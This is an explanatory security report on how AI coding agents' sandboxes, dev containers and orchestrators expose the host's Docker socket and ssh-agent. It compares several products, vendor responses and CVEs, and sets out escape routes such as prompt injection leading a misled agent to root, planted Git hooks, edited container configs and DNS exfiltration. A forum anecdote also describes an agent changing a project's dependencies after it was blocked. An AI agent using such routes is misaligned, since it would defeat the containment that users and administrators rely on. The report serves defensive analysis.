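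The sandbox therefore has to block the connection itself. Rules against writing files may not do this, for the same reason that a read-only mount doesn't. On Macs, whether the connection succeeds seems to depend on the network rules. In *MacOS sandbox blocking Docker socket connection*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user made Docker's directory writable, following an example in Cursor's documentation, but the sandbox still blocked the connection. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, suggested allowing all network traffic instead. A reply in a similar thread, *Cursor agent is unable to run terminal commands that connect to Docker*, confirms that this setting also allows Unix sockets for Docker. A user who allowed all network traffic so that the agent could download packages might therefore have given it access to Docker too, although the setting's name doesn't suggest this.

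On Linux, Claude Code's socket filter can't see a socket's path, so it has to block all Unix sockets or none, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* reports that blocking them all prevents signed Git commits and stops users from listing the keys in their ssh-agent. The only setting that lifts the filter opens every socket, so a user who turns it on to sign commits also opens the Docker socket. The Magpie guide's alternative is to run each affected command outside the sandbox.

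Programs other than Docker can also act for a sandboxed command. On WSL 2, Linux commands start Windows programs through a Unix socket, and the setting that opens all sockets opens this one too. Mac applications control each other through Apple Events, which a command could use to make another application act for it, but Claude Code blocks Apple Events by default. Anthropic also warns that commands allowed to connect to local network ports can act outside the sandbox through a service that has no password, such as a debugger.

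Zed, which makes a code editor, blocks all Unix sockets for sandboxed commands. The company says a command could otherwise use a container daemon or the desktop's messaging system to run something outside the sandbox.

### The July 2026 report and the three answers

Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All* (July 2026) reported that Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI could, in some configurations, reach Docker from inside their sandboxes. The three companies responded very differently.

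According to Pillar Security, Cursor agreed that Docker access belonged outside the sandbox, released a fix and settled on a high severity rating for the flaw. NIST's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), published on 11 August, probably describes the same flaw. In versions of Cursor for Mac before 3.0.0, an AI agent could use Docker to read and change the user's home directory and run commands on the computer with the user's rights, without a further prompt. GitHub rated its severity 7.7 out of 10.

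The two accounts list different conditions. NIST says that Docker Desktop and a command-line tool for dev containers had to be installed. Pillar Security says that the user had to have turned on network access for sandboxed commands. If Pillar is right, Cursor accepted responsibility for an exposure that existed only if the user had changed a setting. Advice on Cursor's support forum had recommended a setting of this kind to people who wanted Docker to work, at least one of whom was then using version 2.6.20.

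Pillar summarized OpenAI's position as "not intended, but not a bug either". OpenAI reportedly said the exposure depended on the user's configuration and declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Google's team reportedly pointed to its documentation. Neither company seems to have published its own account of these answers.

The technology news site Techzine reported that the Docker problem was fixed in all three products. This fits Cursor but is hard to reconcile with Pillar's account of Codex. OpenAI did fix another problem from the same research and paid the researchers a reward for it. In that case, Codex approved a Git command by its name alone, although the command's options could make changes. So OpenAI was willing to accept this team's findings, but it seems to have treated a failed check differently from a setting that allowed too much.

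### The settings compared

The documentation of the four tools differs both in how much control it offers over sockets and in how clearly it describes the danger.

| Tool | Does the sandbox block Unix sockets by default? | How to allow one | Warning about Docker | Can commands reach the ssh-agent socket? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Presumably, while the network is off. With the network on, only if the network proxy is on too | List its path in the proxy's settings | Calls socket access an "escape hatch" to use sparingly | Undocumented; probably follows the same rules |
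| Cursor | Yes on macOS; unclear on Linux | No setting for a single socket; run the command outside the sandbox | None in the sandbox reference | Undocumented; probably not by default on macOS |
| Gemini CLI | Undocumented; the default macOS rules allow network access | No setting on macOS; mount it if the sandbox is a container | None | Undocumented; probably yes with the default macOS rules |
| Claude Code | Yes on macOS; on Linux only with an optional filter | List its path on macOS; allow all sockets on Linux | Says access to the Docker socket effectively gives access to the host | No, if the sandbox is on and blocks Unix sockets |

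OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted connections unless the user also turns on a separate network proxy, which is off by default. With the proxy on, commands can reach only the Unix sockets the user lists. OpenAI's *Permissions*, using the Docker socket as its example, describes a newer system, still in beta, that relies on the same kind of list.

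Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* has no field for sockets. The forum user had followed its example for a web project, which makes the .docker directory writable "for container operations". Cursor's *Terminal* describes an "Allow All" network option and a separate setting that lets users list commands to run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

Google advises users to pick the strictest rules that still let them work, but doesn't mention that a command could control Docker. It also tells people who run Gemini CLI in a container, and want to sandbox its commands too, to mount the host's Docker socket in that container. Gemini CLI needs the socket to start the sandbox containers, but the socket also gives it control of the host.

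The tools also behave differently when they can't enforce their rules. On Macs, Codex refuses to run the command. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing. On Linux, if only the optional socket filter is missing, Claude Code still limits file and network access but doesn't block access to Unix sockets. A panel shows that the filter is missing, but a user who never opens the panel could easily assume that the sandbox is complete.

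### What this means for ssh-agent

Of the four companies, only Anthropic seems to mention ssh-agent, and only as a possible reason why Git fails over SSH. The sandbox may block the socket, so Anthropic tells users on Linux to make sure commands can read the key file.

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly every file on the computer, and Cursor's always leaves the .ssh directory readable. A coding agent that can't reach ssh-agent may therefore still be able to copy private keys from disk, though ssh-agent itself would never release them. Blocking the socket protects keys that have a passphrase but does little for those without one. Cursor has a stricter setting that lets commands read only the list of known servers in .ssh, and Claude Code users can block the directory themselves.

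Logging in with a key held by ssh-agent also requires a network connection to the server. In Claude Code, plain ssh can't connect from inside the sandbox, though Git over SSH works on Linux once the user allows the server. An AI agent with access to ssh-agent but no network could still sign commits. If one setting opens both the network and the sockets, the AI agent could also log in to other machines, unless the user has restricted the keys to certain destinations.

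### A flaw in the product or a choice by the user

OpenAI has a reasonable case. Codex starts with the network off, and its documentation labels network access an elevated risk, so a user who turns it on has chosen to widen the sandbox. Codex also has a setting that removes the sandbox, and nobody would call the resulting unrestricted access a flaw. Docker's power comes from its own design, which Docker documents. A CVE usually identifies the version administrators should install, but a new version doesn't help if the cause is a setting that works as intended.

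Blocking Docker also interferes with ordinary development work. One user on the Cursor forum kept a test database in a container, and the AI agent couldn't run the project's tests because it couldn't connect. An administrator for a large organisation said that the sandbox was "pretty limited" for its developers without Docker, but couldn't give everyone's commands full network access as a workaround.

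In another thread, *Auto-review, sandbox and the Docker*, a user told the AI agent to run everything in the project's containers. The agent couldn't reach them, so it used different versions of the tools on the user's machine, then tried to change the project's dependencies to match. The reply said the sandbox had no separate switch for Docker because isolation was "the whole point of the mode". It suggested running commands outside the sandbox, either from an approved list or with a prompt.

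*Claude Code Sandbox*, by the software company makandra, tells readers to allow all Unix sockets so that tests can reach their database, and notes that this makes every socket on the system available. makandra considers the risk acceptable because Claude Code would otherwise be unable to run tests or would have to leave the sandbox more often. This is a serious argument, since a looser sandbox that people keep on may protect them better than a strict one they keep bypassing. However, if the user's account can open the Docker socket, the looser sandbox no longer reliably limits which files the AI agent can change.

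The argument for calling the exposure a flaw is that a sandbox should enforce the limits the user hasn't turned off. OpenAI tells Codex users that they don't have to rely only on the AI agent's intentions, because it works "inside enforced limits". Someone who turns on network access gives up the limit on connections, but can reasonably expect the limit on writing files to still apply. If a command can reach Docker, it can get around that limit too, without a prompt, so a user who agreed to downloads may also have given the command access to their whole home directory.

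An attacker could also exploit the setting long after the user had forgotten it. Pillar Security points out that the attacker's instructions could be in a document that the AI agent reads during normal work. A user who allowed network access, perhaps for a single task, would also have let the attacker decide how to use Docker.

Claude Code can take socket settings, within some limits, from a file in the project's repository, so whoever wrote that file may have opened the sockets for everyone who works on the project. Administrators can prevent this by requiring the sandbox through centrally managed settings. Claude Code then ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox.

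Codex can already block local sockets while allowing network access, but only if the user turns on the proxy. OpenAI could apply the same rule whenever the sandbox is on, and keep the list of permitted sockets for people who need Docker.

Perhaps the fairest test is whether the setting makes clear what it opens. A user who adds /var/run/docker.sock to a list in Codex or Claude Code, next to a warning, has chosen to expose Docker. Turning on network access doesn't involve that choice, so the resulting exposure is better treated as a flaw even though it depends on a setting. By this test, Cursor's answer was right and OpenAI's was too narrow. Google's case would be the weakest if the default macOS rules were enough to expose Docker, because the user would only have turned on the sandbox.

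Treating it as a flaw would still let people use Docker, because Cursor and Claude Code can both run Docker commands outside the sandbox, usually after asking the user. But the prompt shows only the command, which may not be enough to judge it. For example, a Claude Code user might let Docker Compose run outside the sandbox. Docker Compose starts a project's containers according to a file in the project, and Anthropic warns that the AI agent can edit that file and then run the command outside the sandbox. The user would see the same command as the day before, even though its effects had changed.

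Tests that start their own containers are harder to exempt safely. Claude Code decides whether to exempt a command by looking at its text, so an exemption for Docker doesn't cover a test script that calls Docker internally. The user has to exempt the script itself, and if the script is in the project's directory, the agent can edit it. Exempting the script therefore gives the agent nearly as much access as an open socket would, and the main remaining protection is that somebody may read the script before approving it.

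## How often dev containers and agent tools expose these sockets

A programmer who doesn't want to rely on a desktop sandbox can run the AI agent in a dev container instead. The project's devcontainer.json file describes the container's tools, settings and mounts, so everyone on a team gets the same setup. The editor's window stays on the desktop, while the terminal, tests and AI agent run inside the container, where they normally have access to the project's files but not the rest of the computer.

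Programmers also want to push code with their own SSH keys and build images with Docker from inside the container, so many tools bring in one or both sockets. Some tools do this by default, some document it as an option, and sometimes users add a socket themselves. Any estimate of how common the exposure is has to account for these differences, because defaults affect people who have never thought about the sockets, and product documentation doesn't cover the ones users mount by hand.

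### ssh-agent in a dev container

The Dev Containers extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, automatically forwards the local ssh-agent if one is running, according to VS Code's *Sharing Git credentials with your container*. macOS usually has one running already, while Windows and Linux users may have to start it.

The extension creates a socket in the container's /tmp directory and relays requests to the ssh-agent on the user's computer. Processes in the container can then use the keys as they could on a server with ordinary agent forwarding. So an AI agent in the container may still be able to use the keys stored in the user's .ssh directory, even if the container hides that directory from it.

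A container can't authenticate through a forwarded ssh-agent that has no keys loaded. However, the guide explains how to load keys, and gives Linux users lines for their login scripts that start ssh-agent and load a key at every login. If someone follows this advice for one project, every dev container they then open in VS Code can use the key, whether or not the project uses SSH.

The extension also shares Git credentials for HTTPS if the user has a program that stores them, so blocking ssh-agent doesn't necessarily stop an AI agent from pushing code.

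DevPod, a tool for creating dev containers, also sets up agent forwarding automatically. DevPod's *Reuse local credentials* calls this method safe, but that is true only of the private keys themselves. DevPod documents a command to turn off credential injection, but users who run it should check that agent forwarding has stopped too.

Forwarding is unreliable in some other editors. A user of Google's Antigravity reported in *SSH Agent Forwarding broken* that the forwarding setting was on and the container had the environment variable that should point to the socket, but the socket never appeared. Forwarding worked in VS Code with the same container.

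Cursor users had similar trouble. A reply in *SSH forwarding doesn’t work with dev containers* suggested adding a bind mount for the ssh-agent socket to devcontainer.json. The suggested entry points to the ssh-agent of whoever opens the project, so if one person commits it to the repository, it can expose each colleague's ssh-agent. In *Anyspheres Dev Container Extension*, a user who recommended mounting the socket also told people to turn off the extension's forwarding setting. So the container may still have access to ssh-agent even when that setting is off.

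Anthropic publishes a dev container for Claude Code but warns that if Claude Code runs there without permission prompts, a malicious project can steal anything accessible inside the container, including Claude Code's own credentials. Anthropic advises users not to mount their .ssh directory and to prefer tokens that expire soon or work for only one repository.

This is good advice, but it doesn't prevent access to ssh-agent, because VS Code's extension forwards the agent's socket without mounting that directory. In a 2025 version of its instructions, Anthropic told users to open the container in VS Code and described a firewall that blocked most outgoing connections but allowed SSH. Unless the user had prevented the forwarding, a misled AI agent in that container could presumably obtain a signature from ssh-agent and reach the server it was trying to log in to.

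### Removing ssh-agent from a dev container

In *Coding agents in secured VS Code dev containers*, the software engineer Demmel explains how to remove the socket and why changing one setting isn't enough.

Demmel first uses remoteEnv, the part of devcontainer.json that sets environment variables, to set SSH_AUTH_SOCK to an empty value so that SSH and Git no longer find ssh-agent. But the socket still exists under a recognisable name in /tmp, and a program can find it by searching the directory. So he also uses postStartCommand, which runs each time the container starts, to delete any socket whose name begins with vscode-ssh-auth.

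A script in the container's image clears the variable again whenever a shell starts. It has to be at the top of the shell's settings file because Claude Code starts shells in a mode that makes Debian's standard file stop after a few lines.

VS Code also creates sockets for its own use, and Demmel cites research by The Red Guild showing that a process in the container can use some of them to run commands on the host. He deletes these every 30 seconds for about five minutes, because some appear more than a minute after the editor connects. The repeated deletion doesn't cover the ssh-agent socket, so a new one could survive if VS Code created it after the container had started, for example when the user reconnected.

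A good way to check the result is to look for the socket file after the editor connects and to list the keys in any ssh-agent that responds. This is a better test than Demmel's suggestion of trying to push code, which should fail, because a failed push shows only that Git found no usable credential.

An AI agent could also undo these settings. Demmel mounts the whole project in the container, including the directory that holds devcontainer.json, so the agent can edit that file, and its changes take effect when the user next rebuilds the container. The file can also specify a command to run on the host before the container starts. Users should review changes to the file or mount its directory read-only, which does work for ordinary files.

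It may be easier to limit the keys on the user's own computer. VS Code can give the container access only to keys in the local ssh-agent, so the user can remove them before opening the container, or load only keys restricted to certain destinations.

In Demmel's setup, the AI agent can read the project's history and make commits, but it can't push them or fetch private code. He reviews the changes and pushes them himself, which he considers an "incredibly good compromise". The setup wouldn't suit a project that must download private packages over SSH during its build.

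### The docker-outside-of-docker feature

Dev containers don't normally include the host's Docker socket. A project can request it by adding a ready-made "feature" called docker-outside-of-docker to its devcontainer.json. The Dev Containers project, which publishes the standard, lists this feature as the work of the standard's maintainers.

Visual Studio Code's *Use Docker or Kubernetes from a container* describes bind-mounting the host's Docker socket into a dev container. This takes fewer resources than running a second daemon inside the container, known as docker-in-docker, and lets the programmer reuse images already on the host.

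According to VS Code's documentation, a request to mount a file from the dev container's /workspace directory fails because the daemon looks for the path on the host. For the same reason, an AI agent with access to the socket can reach host files that the dev container was supposed to hide.

LASP's *Advanced Docker Topics*, a guide for developers at a space physics laboratory, warns that neither approach is secure. It also says that people commonly need to run containers from inside dev containers, but this is one laboratory's impression, not a measurement.

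An AI agent running under a non-root account in the container may still have access to Docker. *Docker outside of Docker Compose*, a template for projects with several containers, turns on Docker access for non-root users by default.

Whoever writes devcontainer.json decides whether to include the feature, but a new contributor who opens the project gets the socket without choosing it. GitHub warns that the file can contain powerful features, including commands its author chose, and tells users to open only repositories they know and trust.

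Many AI agents in dev containers need Docker only to read the logs of a database or another service. To allow this, Demmel puts Tecnativa's filtering proxy in front of the socket and blocks requests that create containers or run commands in them. If the agent needs to start a database backup, he suggests a small web service that does only that.

### Codespaces and the size of the host

GitHub Codespaces runs dev containers on GitHub's machines and deliberately gives users access to the Docker socket. GitHub tells security researchers that it expects users to have root in the container, access to the Docker socket and the ability to mount host directories, so it doesn't reward reports about them. It would reward only reports showing that a user could cross the virtual machine's boundary, for example to reach another user's codespace or GitHub's internal systems.

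This is reasonable because each codespace has its own virtual machine and network, and moves to a new virtual machine at every restart. Root access to that machine gives an AI agent little that it didn't already have, because the container already holds the project and the user's secrets for it, which GitHub supplies as environment variables.

The greater risk is what the AI agent can do with those secrets and with the codespace's GitHub token, which expires automatically. The token grants write access to the repository if the user has it, and it also covers any other repositories to which the user has authorised access. Codespaces can make outgoing connections to the internet, so a misled agent could send the secrets elsewhere without using Docker.

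On a Linux laptop with an ordinary Docker daemon, the same socket would give access to every file on the machine. A survey that counted both setups as "Docker socket exposed" would group very different risks together.

### Five products compared

OpenHands, an open-source system for running AI coding agents, runs the server that executes the agent's commands in a Docker container by default. In an older setup, described in Clarifai's copy of the version 0.51 instructions, the main application also runs in a container and has the host's Docker socket mounted. OpenHands no longer actively maintains its old command-line program and directs people who want a maintained local installation to the newer Agent Canvas.

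| Product | Does it expose ssh-agent? | Does it expose the Docker socket? | What does the Docker socket control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code Dev Containers | By default, if one is running | As a documented option | The user's computer, or Docker's virtual machine on it |
| docker-outside-of-docker | No, but the editor may | Yes, once a project adds the feature | The user's computer, or Docker's virtual machine on it |
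| GitHub Codespaces | GitHub's security guide describes a token for Git, not a forwarded ssh-agent | By default | The codespace's own virtual machine |
| Anthropic's dev container | Presumably by default if the user opens it in VS Code | Presumably only if the user adds it | The user's computer, or Docker's virtual machine on it |
| OpenHands, older Docker setup | Presumably only if the user adds it | By default, to the main application | The machine that runs the daemon |

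Troubleshooting advice can also widen the exposure. If the Docker socket refuses a connection, OpenHands tells the user to join the docker group, which fixes the error but also gives everything else in the user's session access to the socket.

### Why orchestrators want the Docker socket

The OpenHands application needs Docker because it creates containers for AI agents to work in. Systems that run several agents at once also need it. They often give each agent a separate container, so that the agents don't overwrite each other's files and a mistake by one does limited damage.

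*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) audits AI tools that attack computer systems to test their security. It describes each tool as having an orchestrator and workers. The orchestrator passes information to the language model, keeps records and sends the model's commands to the workers, usually containers, which run them.

An orchestrator has to create workers as tasks arrive because nobody can know in advance how many it will need. If the orchestrator runs in a container, the easiest way to create them is to mount the host's Docker socket in that container. The workers then run as sibling containers.

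Warp, which sells a terminal and a platform for AI agents, recommends this arrangement to customers who run tasks on their own machines. The customer runs a program in a container with the host's Docker socket mounted, and the program creates another container for each task. Warp's *Managed self-hosting* calls the program a worker, but in Pasquini and colleagues' terms it does the job of an orchestrator.

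Other products make socket access optional. OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, sets up its Docker sandbox only if the user asks for it, according to a copy of its documentation kept by openskynet. An earlier version of Docker's sandbox for AI agents had an option to mount the host's Docker socket inside it. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warned that this could let the agent escape the sandbox, and told users to choose the option only if they fully trusted the code. In the newer Docker Sandboxes, the agent has no direct path to the host's daemon, though Docker says that processes in a sandbox can use a forwarded ssh-agent socket.

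### When a worker or an orchestrator is misled

Suppose a company uses an orchestrator to maintain its online shop. One worker reads customers' bug reports, another changes the code and a third runs the tests. An attacker submits a bug report with hidden instructions, and the model directing the first worker follows them.

If only the orchestrator has the Docker socket, the attacker's commands run in the first worker's container. They can change its files, copy any passwords it holds and use its network connection, but they can't access the other containers directly. The attacker can still influence the other workers by sending false information. The first worker might report that fixing the bug requires removing a login check, and the orchestrator might pass this on to the second worker, which removes the check. Container isolation doesn't prevent this, because the messages travel through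 the channels intended for them.

Whether the attacker can also take over the host depends on how much the orchestrator lets the model decide. If the orchestrator's code starts every worker from the same image with the same mounts, and the model supplies only a task description, a misled model could only start more workers of the same kind. If the model can choose the image and mounts, the false report might lead it to request a container that includes the host's whole file system. The orchestrator would then be a confused deputy, like the web server in Docker's example.

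An attacker might also exploit a bug in how the orchestrator processes the workers' output to run code in the orchestrator itself. With the socket mounted there, the orchestrator's container would offer the host almost no protection.

If the workers also have the socket, an attacker who misleads the first worker can use its socket to gain root on the host, without having to mislead the orchestrator or find a bug in it. The attacker can then change the code the second worker is writing, falsify the third worker's test results and take the passwords stored in the orchestrator. Putting the workers in separate containers would not prevent this.

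Giving the socket only to the orchestrator is safer, but security then depends heavily on the orchestrator's code. Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the system as if the workers were hostile. Workers should hold no secrets and have no Docker socket, and the orchestrator should be on a separate network. Workers and orchestrator should exchange files through a narrow, supervised channel instead of a shared directory, and the orchestrator should avoid running tools itself.

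Developers are tempted to break these rules for workers like the third. If its tests start a database in a container, it needs a Docker daemon, and the host already has one running. A private daemon would let it run the database without giving it control of the other containers.

### The count from 12 security tools

In a June 2026 audit of 12 open-source tools, Pasquini and colleagues list the ways they escaped from the tools' containers. They report there that two of the tools, DarkMoon and PentAGI, mount the host's Docker socket where the model runs commands. They call this the default only for PentAGI, but they also say they deployed all the tools in their default configurations.

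The result for PentAGI is uncertain because another table in the same paper marks its socket as available only to the orchestrator. That table marks the socket in CAI, a third tool, the same way and limits it to CAI's development setup. The count is therefore one or two of 12, depending on whether PentAGI is included. If PentAGI's commands run in a separate container without the socket, the only case that the paper describes as a default no longer counts.

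They base that claim on PentAGI's example settings file, which turns on Docker access. The quick start in PentAGI's installation guide begins with downloading this file, so people who follow it presumably get the mount without choosing it.

Most of the authors work for Cracken, a security firm that sells its own AI product for testing defences, so they have a commercial interest in the weaknesses of free alternatives. The tools are also atypical because they run hacking software, some of which needs unusually deep access to the network, and their developers may be more willing than others to loosen a container's isolation. Three of the 12 have no sandbox and run the model's commands directly on the user's machine. If the user belongs to the docker group, those commands can reach Docker without a mounted socket, and the count doesn't include this kind of access.

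The sample is also very small. Two cases in a random sample of 12 from all AI tools would be compatible with a true share between about 5% and 45%, but this sample contains only the most popular tools of one kind.

The audit counts each tool once, however many people use it, so the share of tools would not be the share of users. In June 2026 PentAGI had 17,668 GitHub stars and DarkMoon had 379. Stars don't measure installations, but the gap suggests that PentAGI's default affects many more people than DarkMoon's.

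### What a sound count would measure

Neither the audit nor the products' documentation provides a reliable rate of socket exposure for AI agents in general. A useful estimate would have to count configuration files, installations and live sessions separately, because the rate differs for each.

Public configuration files are the easiest to count. Researchers could take a random sample of repositories with a devcontainer.json or Compose file on a given date and report how many mount a Docker socket or include docker-outside-of-docker. But a simple text search would count Demmel's project as exposed, because his Compose file mounts the socket in the filtering proxy. It would also miss VS Code's automatic forwarding of ssh-agent, which needs no entry in the file. The count would also give a repository unopened for years the same weight as one used daily by a thousand programmers.

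A survey could find these defaults by recording which tools people have installed, how the tools are configured and whether the users are in the docker group, but it would still get some cases wrong. The Antigravity user had forwarding turned on but no working socket, and a Cursor user may have turned the setting off and mounted the socket by hand.

The most informative measure would be the share of live AI agent sessions that can reach a working socket. With the user's consent, the makers of coding tools could run a short test in the same environment as the agent's commands. The test would request the list of public keys from ssh-agent and the version number from the Docker daemon. Neither request changes anything, and the makers would need to record only whether each socket responded and whether ssh-agent held any keys.

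If the test finds Docker, it would also have to record whether the daemon runs as root and on which machine, so that a codespace doesn't count the same as a laptop. It should also note whether a filtering proxy sits in front of the daemon, since a proxy may answer the version request too. For ssh-agent, the number of keys doesn't show what they give access to.

The researchers should sample users and take one session from each, because sessions on the same machine will usually give the same result. If the true share were around 10%, estimating it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 865 randomly chosen users:

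n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 864.4

Each product or operating system reported separately would need its own sample of about that size. macOS and Linux should be sampled separately from the start, since VS Code's default depends on whether an ssh-agent is already running.

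## Docker Sandboxes and a separate container daemon for each AI agent

An AI agent that builds images or tests code against a database needs a Docker daemon, but it doesn't need the host's. Docker Sandboxes, which users start with the `sbx` command, runs each AI agent in its own microVM with a private Docker daemon. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each microVM has its own Linux kernel, and the agent can use sudo to become root inside the microVM. Docker relies on the microVM's boundary to protect the host, not on restrictions inside it.

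### One request, two daemons

Suppose an AI agent is working on an online shop and wants to build the shop's image and run it in a container. In a sandbox, the request goes like this:

1. The docker command sends the build request to the private daemon inside the microVM.
2. The daemon downloads the base image that the shop's image builds on. The download passes through a proxy on the host, which checks whether the sandbox's network policy allows the destination.
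3. The daemon builds the new image and stores it inside the microVM.
4. The daemon starts the container on the microVM's kernel. If the request includes directories to mount, the daemon looks for them in the microVM's file system.

If the host's socket were mounted, the same request would go to the host's daemon. That daemon would store the image with the user's own images, look for the directories on the host and start the container next to the user's other containers.

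The difference matters most if an attacker tricks the AI agent into requesting a privileged container with the root directory mounted. On a Linux host with an ordinary Docker daemon, the mounted socket would give the attacker root on the host. The private daemon would give them root only in the microVM, where the agent already has root through sudo. They could ruin the sandbox, but the user can delete it and start another. Because the damage is limited to the sandbox, nobody has to write rules to separate harmless containers from dangerous ones, as they would for a filtering proxy on a shared host.

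The sandbox's private daemon has no direct connection to the host's daemon, but Docker's documentation describes several other connections between the sandbox and the host. Docker's own *Why MicroVMs* is therefore too broad in claiming that the design leaves "no path back to the host".

### What still crosses the boundary

A completely isolated AI agent would be of little use, so Docker lets some things through:

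- files in any project directory the user shares, and a store of "skills" (reusable instructions for AI agents), which is read-only by default
- outgoing network connections, if the policy allows the destination
- credentials for AI services and GitHub, which the host's proxy adds to requests
- requests to the user's ssh-agent
- requests to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI agents through a common protocol
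- files the user copies in or out, and network ports the user publishes

Until recently, a sandbox could also put text on the host's clipboard. Docker made this optional in version 0.51.0, released on 3 November 2026.

MCP servers can restore an AI agent's access to the host's Docker daemon. Docker's *Architecture* explains that local MCP servers run on the host, and that a server packaged as a container uses the host's Docker. A server that runs any docker command it receives would give the AI agent control of the host's daemon, even though the agent can't open the socket itself, while a server that always runs the same documentation search gives the agent little extra authority. The user has to register the server first, but may not realise that it runs outside the sandbox.

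A sandbox's environment file can also specify commands to run on the host with the user's rights. sbx shows these commands and prompts for approval, which protects only users who read them.

### What the AI agent can change in a project

Users can share a project with the sandbox in two ways, or not share it at all.

| Mode | What the AI agent can read on the host | What it can change on the host | When its work reaches the host |
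|---|---|---|---|
| No host workspace | No project files | No project files | When the user copies it out |
| Direct mount | The shared directory | Everything in the shared directory | Immediately |
| Clone | The whole repository, including files Git doesn't track | Nothing in the repository | When the user fetches it |

By default, `sbx run` uses direct mount, which shares the current directory. A DZone article warns that if this is the home directory, the AI agent can read and change everything in it.

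An attacker can escape the sandbox through even a well-chosen project directory. Git repositories can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit. A misled AI agent could write a hook in the shared directory, and Git would run it with the user's rights the next time the user commits on the host. If the user belongs to the docker group, the script could use the host's Docker socket to gain root. This attack doesn't require a flaw in the virtual machine, because the user's own commit starts the script.

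Docker warns about this and points out that new hooks don't show up in Git's usual list of changes. Build files and editor settings can have the same effect. Docker advises treating the files like a contribution from a stranger and reviewing them before committing, building or opening the project in an editor. If a file in the project is a hard link, a second name for a file stored elsewhere on the host, the AI agent can change that file too, and reviewing changes won't reveal this gap.

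Clone mode avoids most of these problems. The sandbox gets a read-only view of the repository and makes its own copy to work on, so it can't plant a hook or change a file on the host. The user fetches the finished work with Git and decides whether to merge it. Malicious code could still run if the user merges it and builds the project, but the user can inspect it before merging.

However, the AI agent can read the project's secrets in clone mode. The read-only view includes files that Git ignores, such as .env files, where programmers often store passwords. A misled agent could send their contents to any destination the network policy allows.

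Clone mode also used to expose the AI agent's copy of the repository to other people with accounts on the same computer, because the user fetched the agent's work through a local network port that required no password. In version 0.54.0, released on 16 November 2026, Docker replaced the port with a Unix socket that only the user can open. File permissions are enough protection here, because anyone who can open the socket is supposed to have access to the whole repository.

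A sandbox with no host workspace gives the AI agent the least access, but the user has to move files by hand. It suits experiments and new projects better than long work on an existing project.

### Git and SSH credentials

If the AI agent needs to open a pull request on GitHub, the user can store a GitHub token on the host. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the sandbox normally receives only a placeholder. When the AI agent sends a request to GitHub, the proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real token. The real token then stays out of the sandbox, so an attacker there can't copy it and use it later from somewhere else.

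The attacker can still use the token through the proxy while the sandbox is running, much as someone with access to an ssh-agent can use its keys without copying them. Docker's example takes the token from GitHub's command-line tool, and that token may give access to many repositories besides the current project's. A token limited to one repository and stored for one sandbox would expose much less.

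However, Docker gives the sandbox access to the host's ssh-agent by default if ssh-agent is running and `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` points to it. *github docker/sbx-releases v0.28.0*, a copy of Docker's release notes, introduces this as a way for AI agents to use existing SSH keys.

Forwarding the user's SSH agent into the sandbox restores part of the authority that the virtual machine removed. If the user's key allows root login on 30 servers, a misled AI agent can log in as root on any of them that the network policy lets it reach.

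The network policy limits only connections that start in the sandbox. *github docker/sbx-releases v0.29.0* lists support for SSH connections in these policies. If the user allows SSH only to the build server, the AI agent can log in there and then reach the other 29 servers, assuming they accept connections from the build server. The sandbox's proxy handles only the connection to the build server.

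The ssh-agent doesn't normally give the AI agent access to the host itself, because the host would have to accept SSH logins with one of the keys and the policy would have to let the sandbox connect to the host's SSH server. The policy doesn't stop a misled AI agent from signing malicious commits, which the user might then push without noticing.

OpenSSH's destination limits would help with the logins, because a key restricted to direct logins to the build server wouldn't work on the other 29 servers. Users who don't need SSH in the sandbox can turn off the forwarding and use a GitHub token instead.

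Developers can easily miss that Docker forwards the ssh-agent into the sandbox by default. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a provisional guide for the university's developers, doesn't mention it. The guide says that secrets on the host aren't available in the sandbox unless the user passes them in, and that developers' machines often hold SSH keys that could affect production systems. A developer who relied on the guide could wrongly conclude that the AI agent can't use those keys.

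### Independent checks and known flaws

The University of Cambridge is trialling Docker Sandboxes but hasn't adopted them as a standard. Its guide describes a microVM as a much stronger boundary than a container, because an attacker has to break out of the virtual machine before reaching the host's kernel. It recommends starting with a restrictive network policy and keeping each project's exceptions in its repository, where colleagues can review them. The guide is a careful user's assessment of the design and doesn't test Docker's implementation. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view, since it required microVMs for all its research container workloads after the July 2026 incident.

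The DZone article reports that a running sandbox, inspected from inside, had no API keys in its environment variables and only 13 processes, including a private Docker daemon and a program that relays requests to ssh-agent. This agrees with Docker's documentation, but it doesn't show whether a hostile program could escape the sandbox.

Security researchers have found several ways to escape Docker Sandboxes. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, compiled from public records, lists 12 flaws from 2026 with an average severity of 6.6 out of 10. Eleven involve channels between the sandbox and the outside, such as shared files, copied files and the network.

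CVE-2026-79994, published on 15 September, is the flaw most relevant to mounted sockets. Docker Sandboxes has a relay that lets the sandbox connect to Unix sockets in the shared project directory. The relay checked that a socket was in that directory, but a hostile sandbox could redirect the path after the check, so that the relay connected to a socket elsewhere on the host. stack.watch doesn't mention the Docker socket, but if the relay's account could open it, the attacker could presumably have used the relay as a confused deputy, in Hardy's sense, to control the host's daemon.

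Another flaw published that day, CVE-2026-77179, affected Macs and scored 9.4. A hostile sandbox could use the file-sharing system to read and change files outside the shared directory, with the rights of the account running the virtual machine.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a flaw, found by Robbe Van Roey of Aikido Security, that let a sandbox in versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 write to some host directories the user had attached as read-only. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes a fault in the network policy, which didn't apply to domain name lookups. A program could send data out by hiding it in the names it looked up, whatever destinations the user had allowed.

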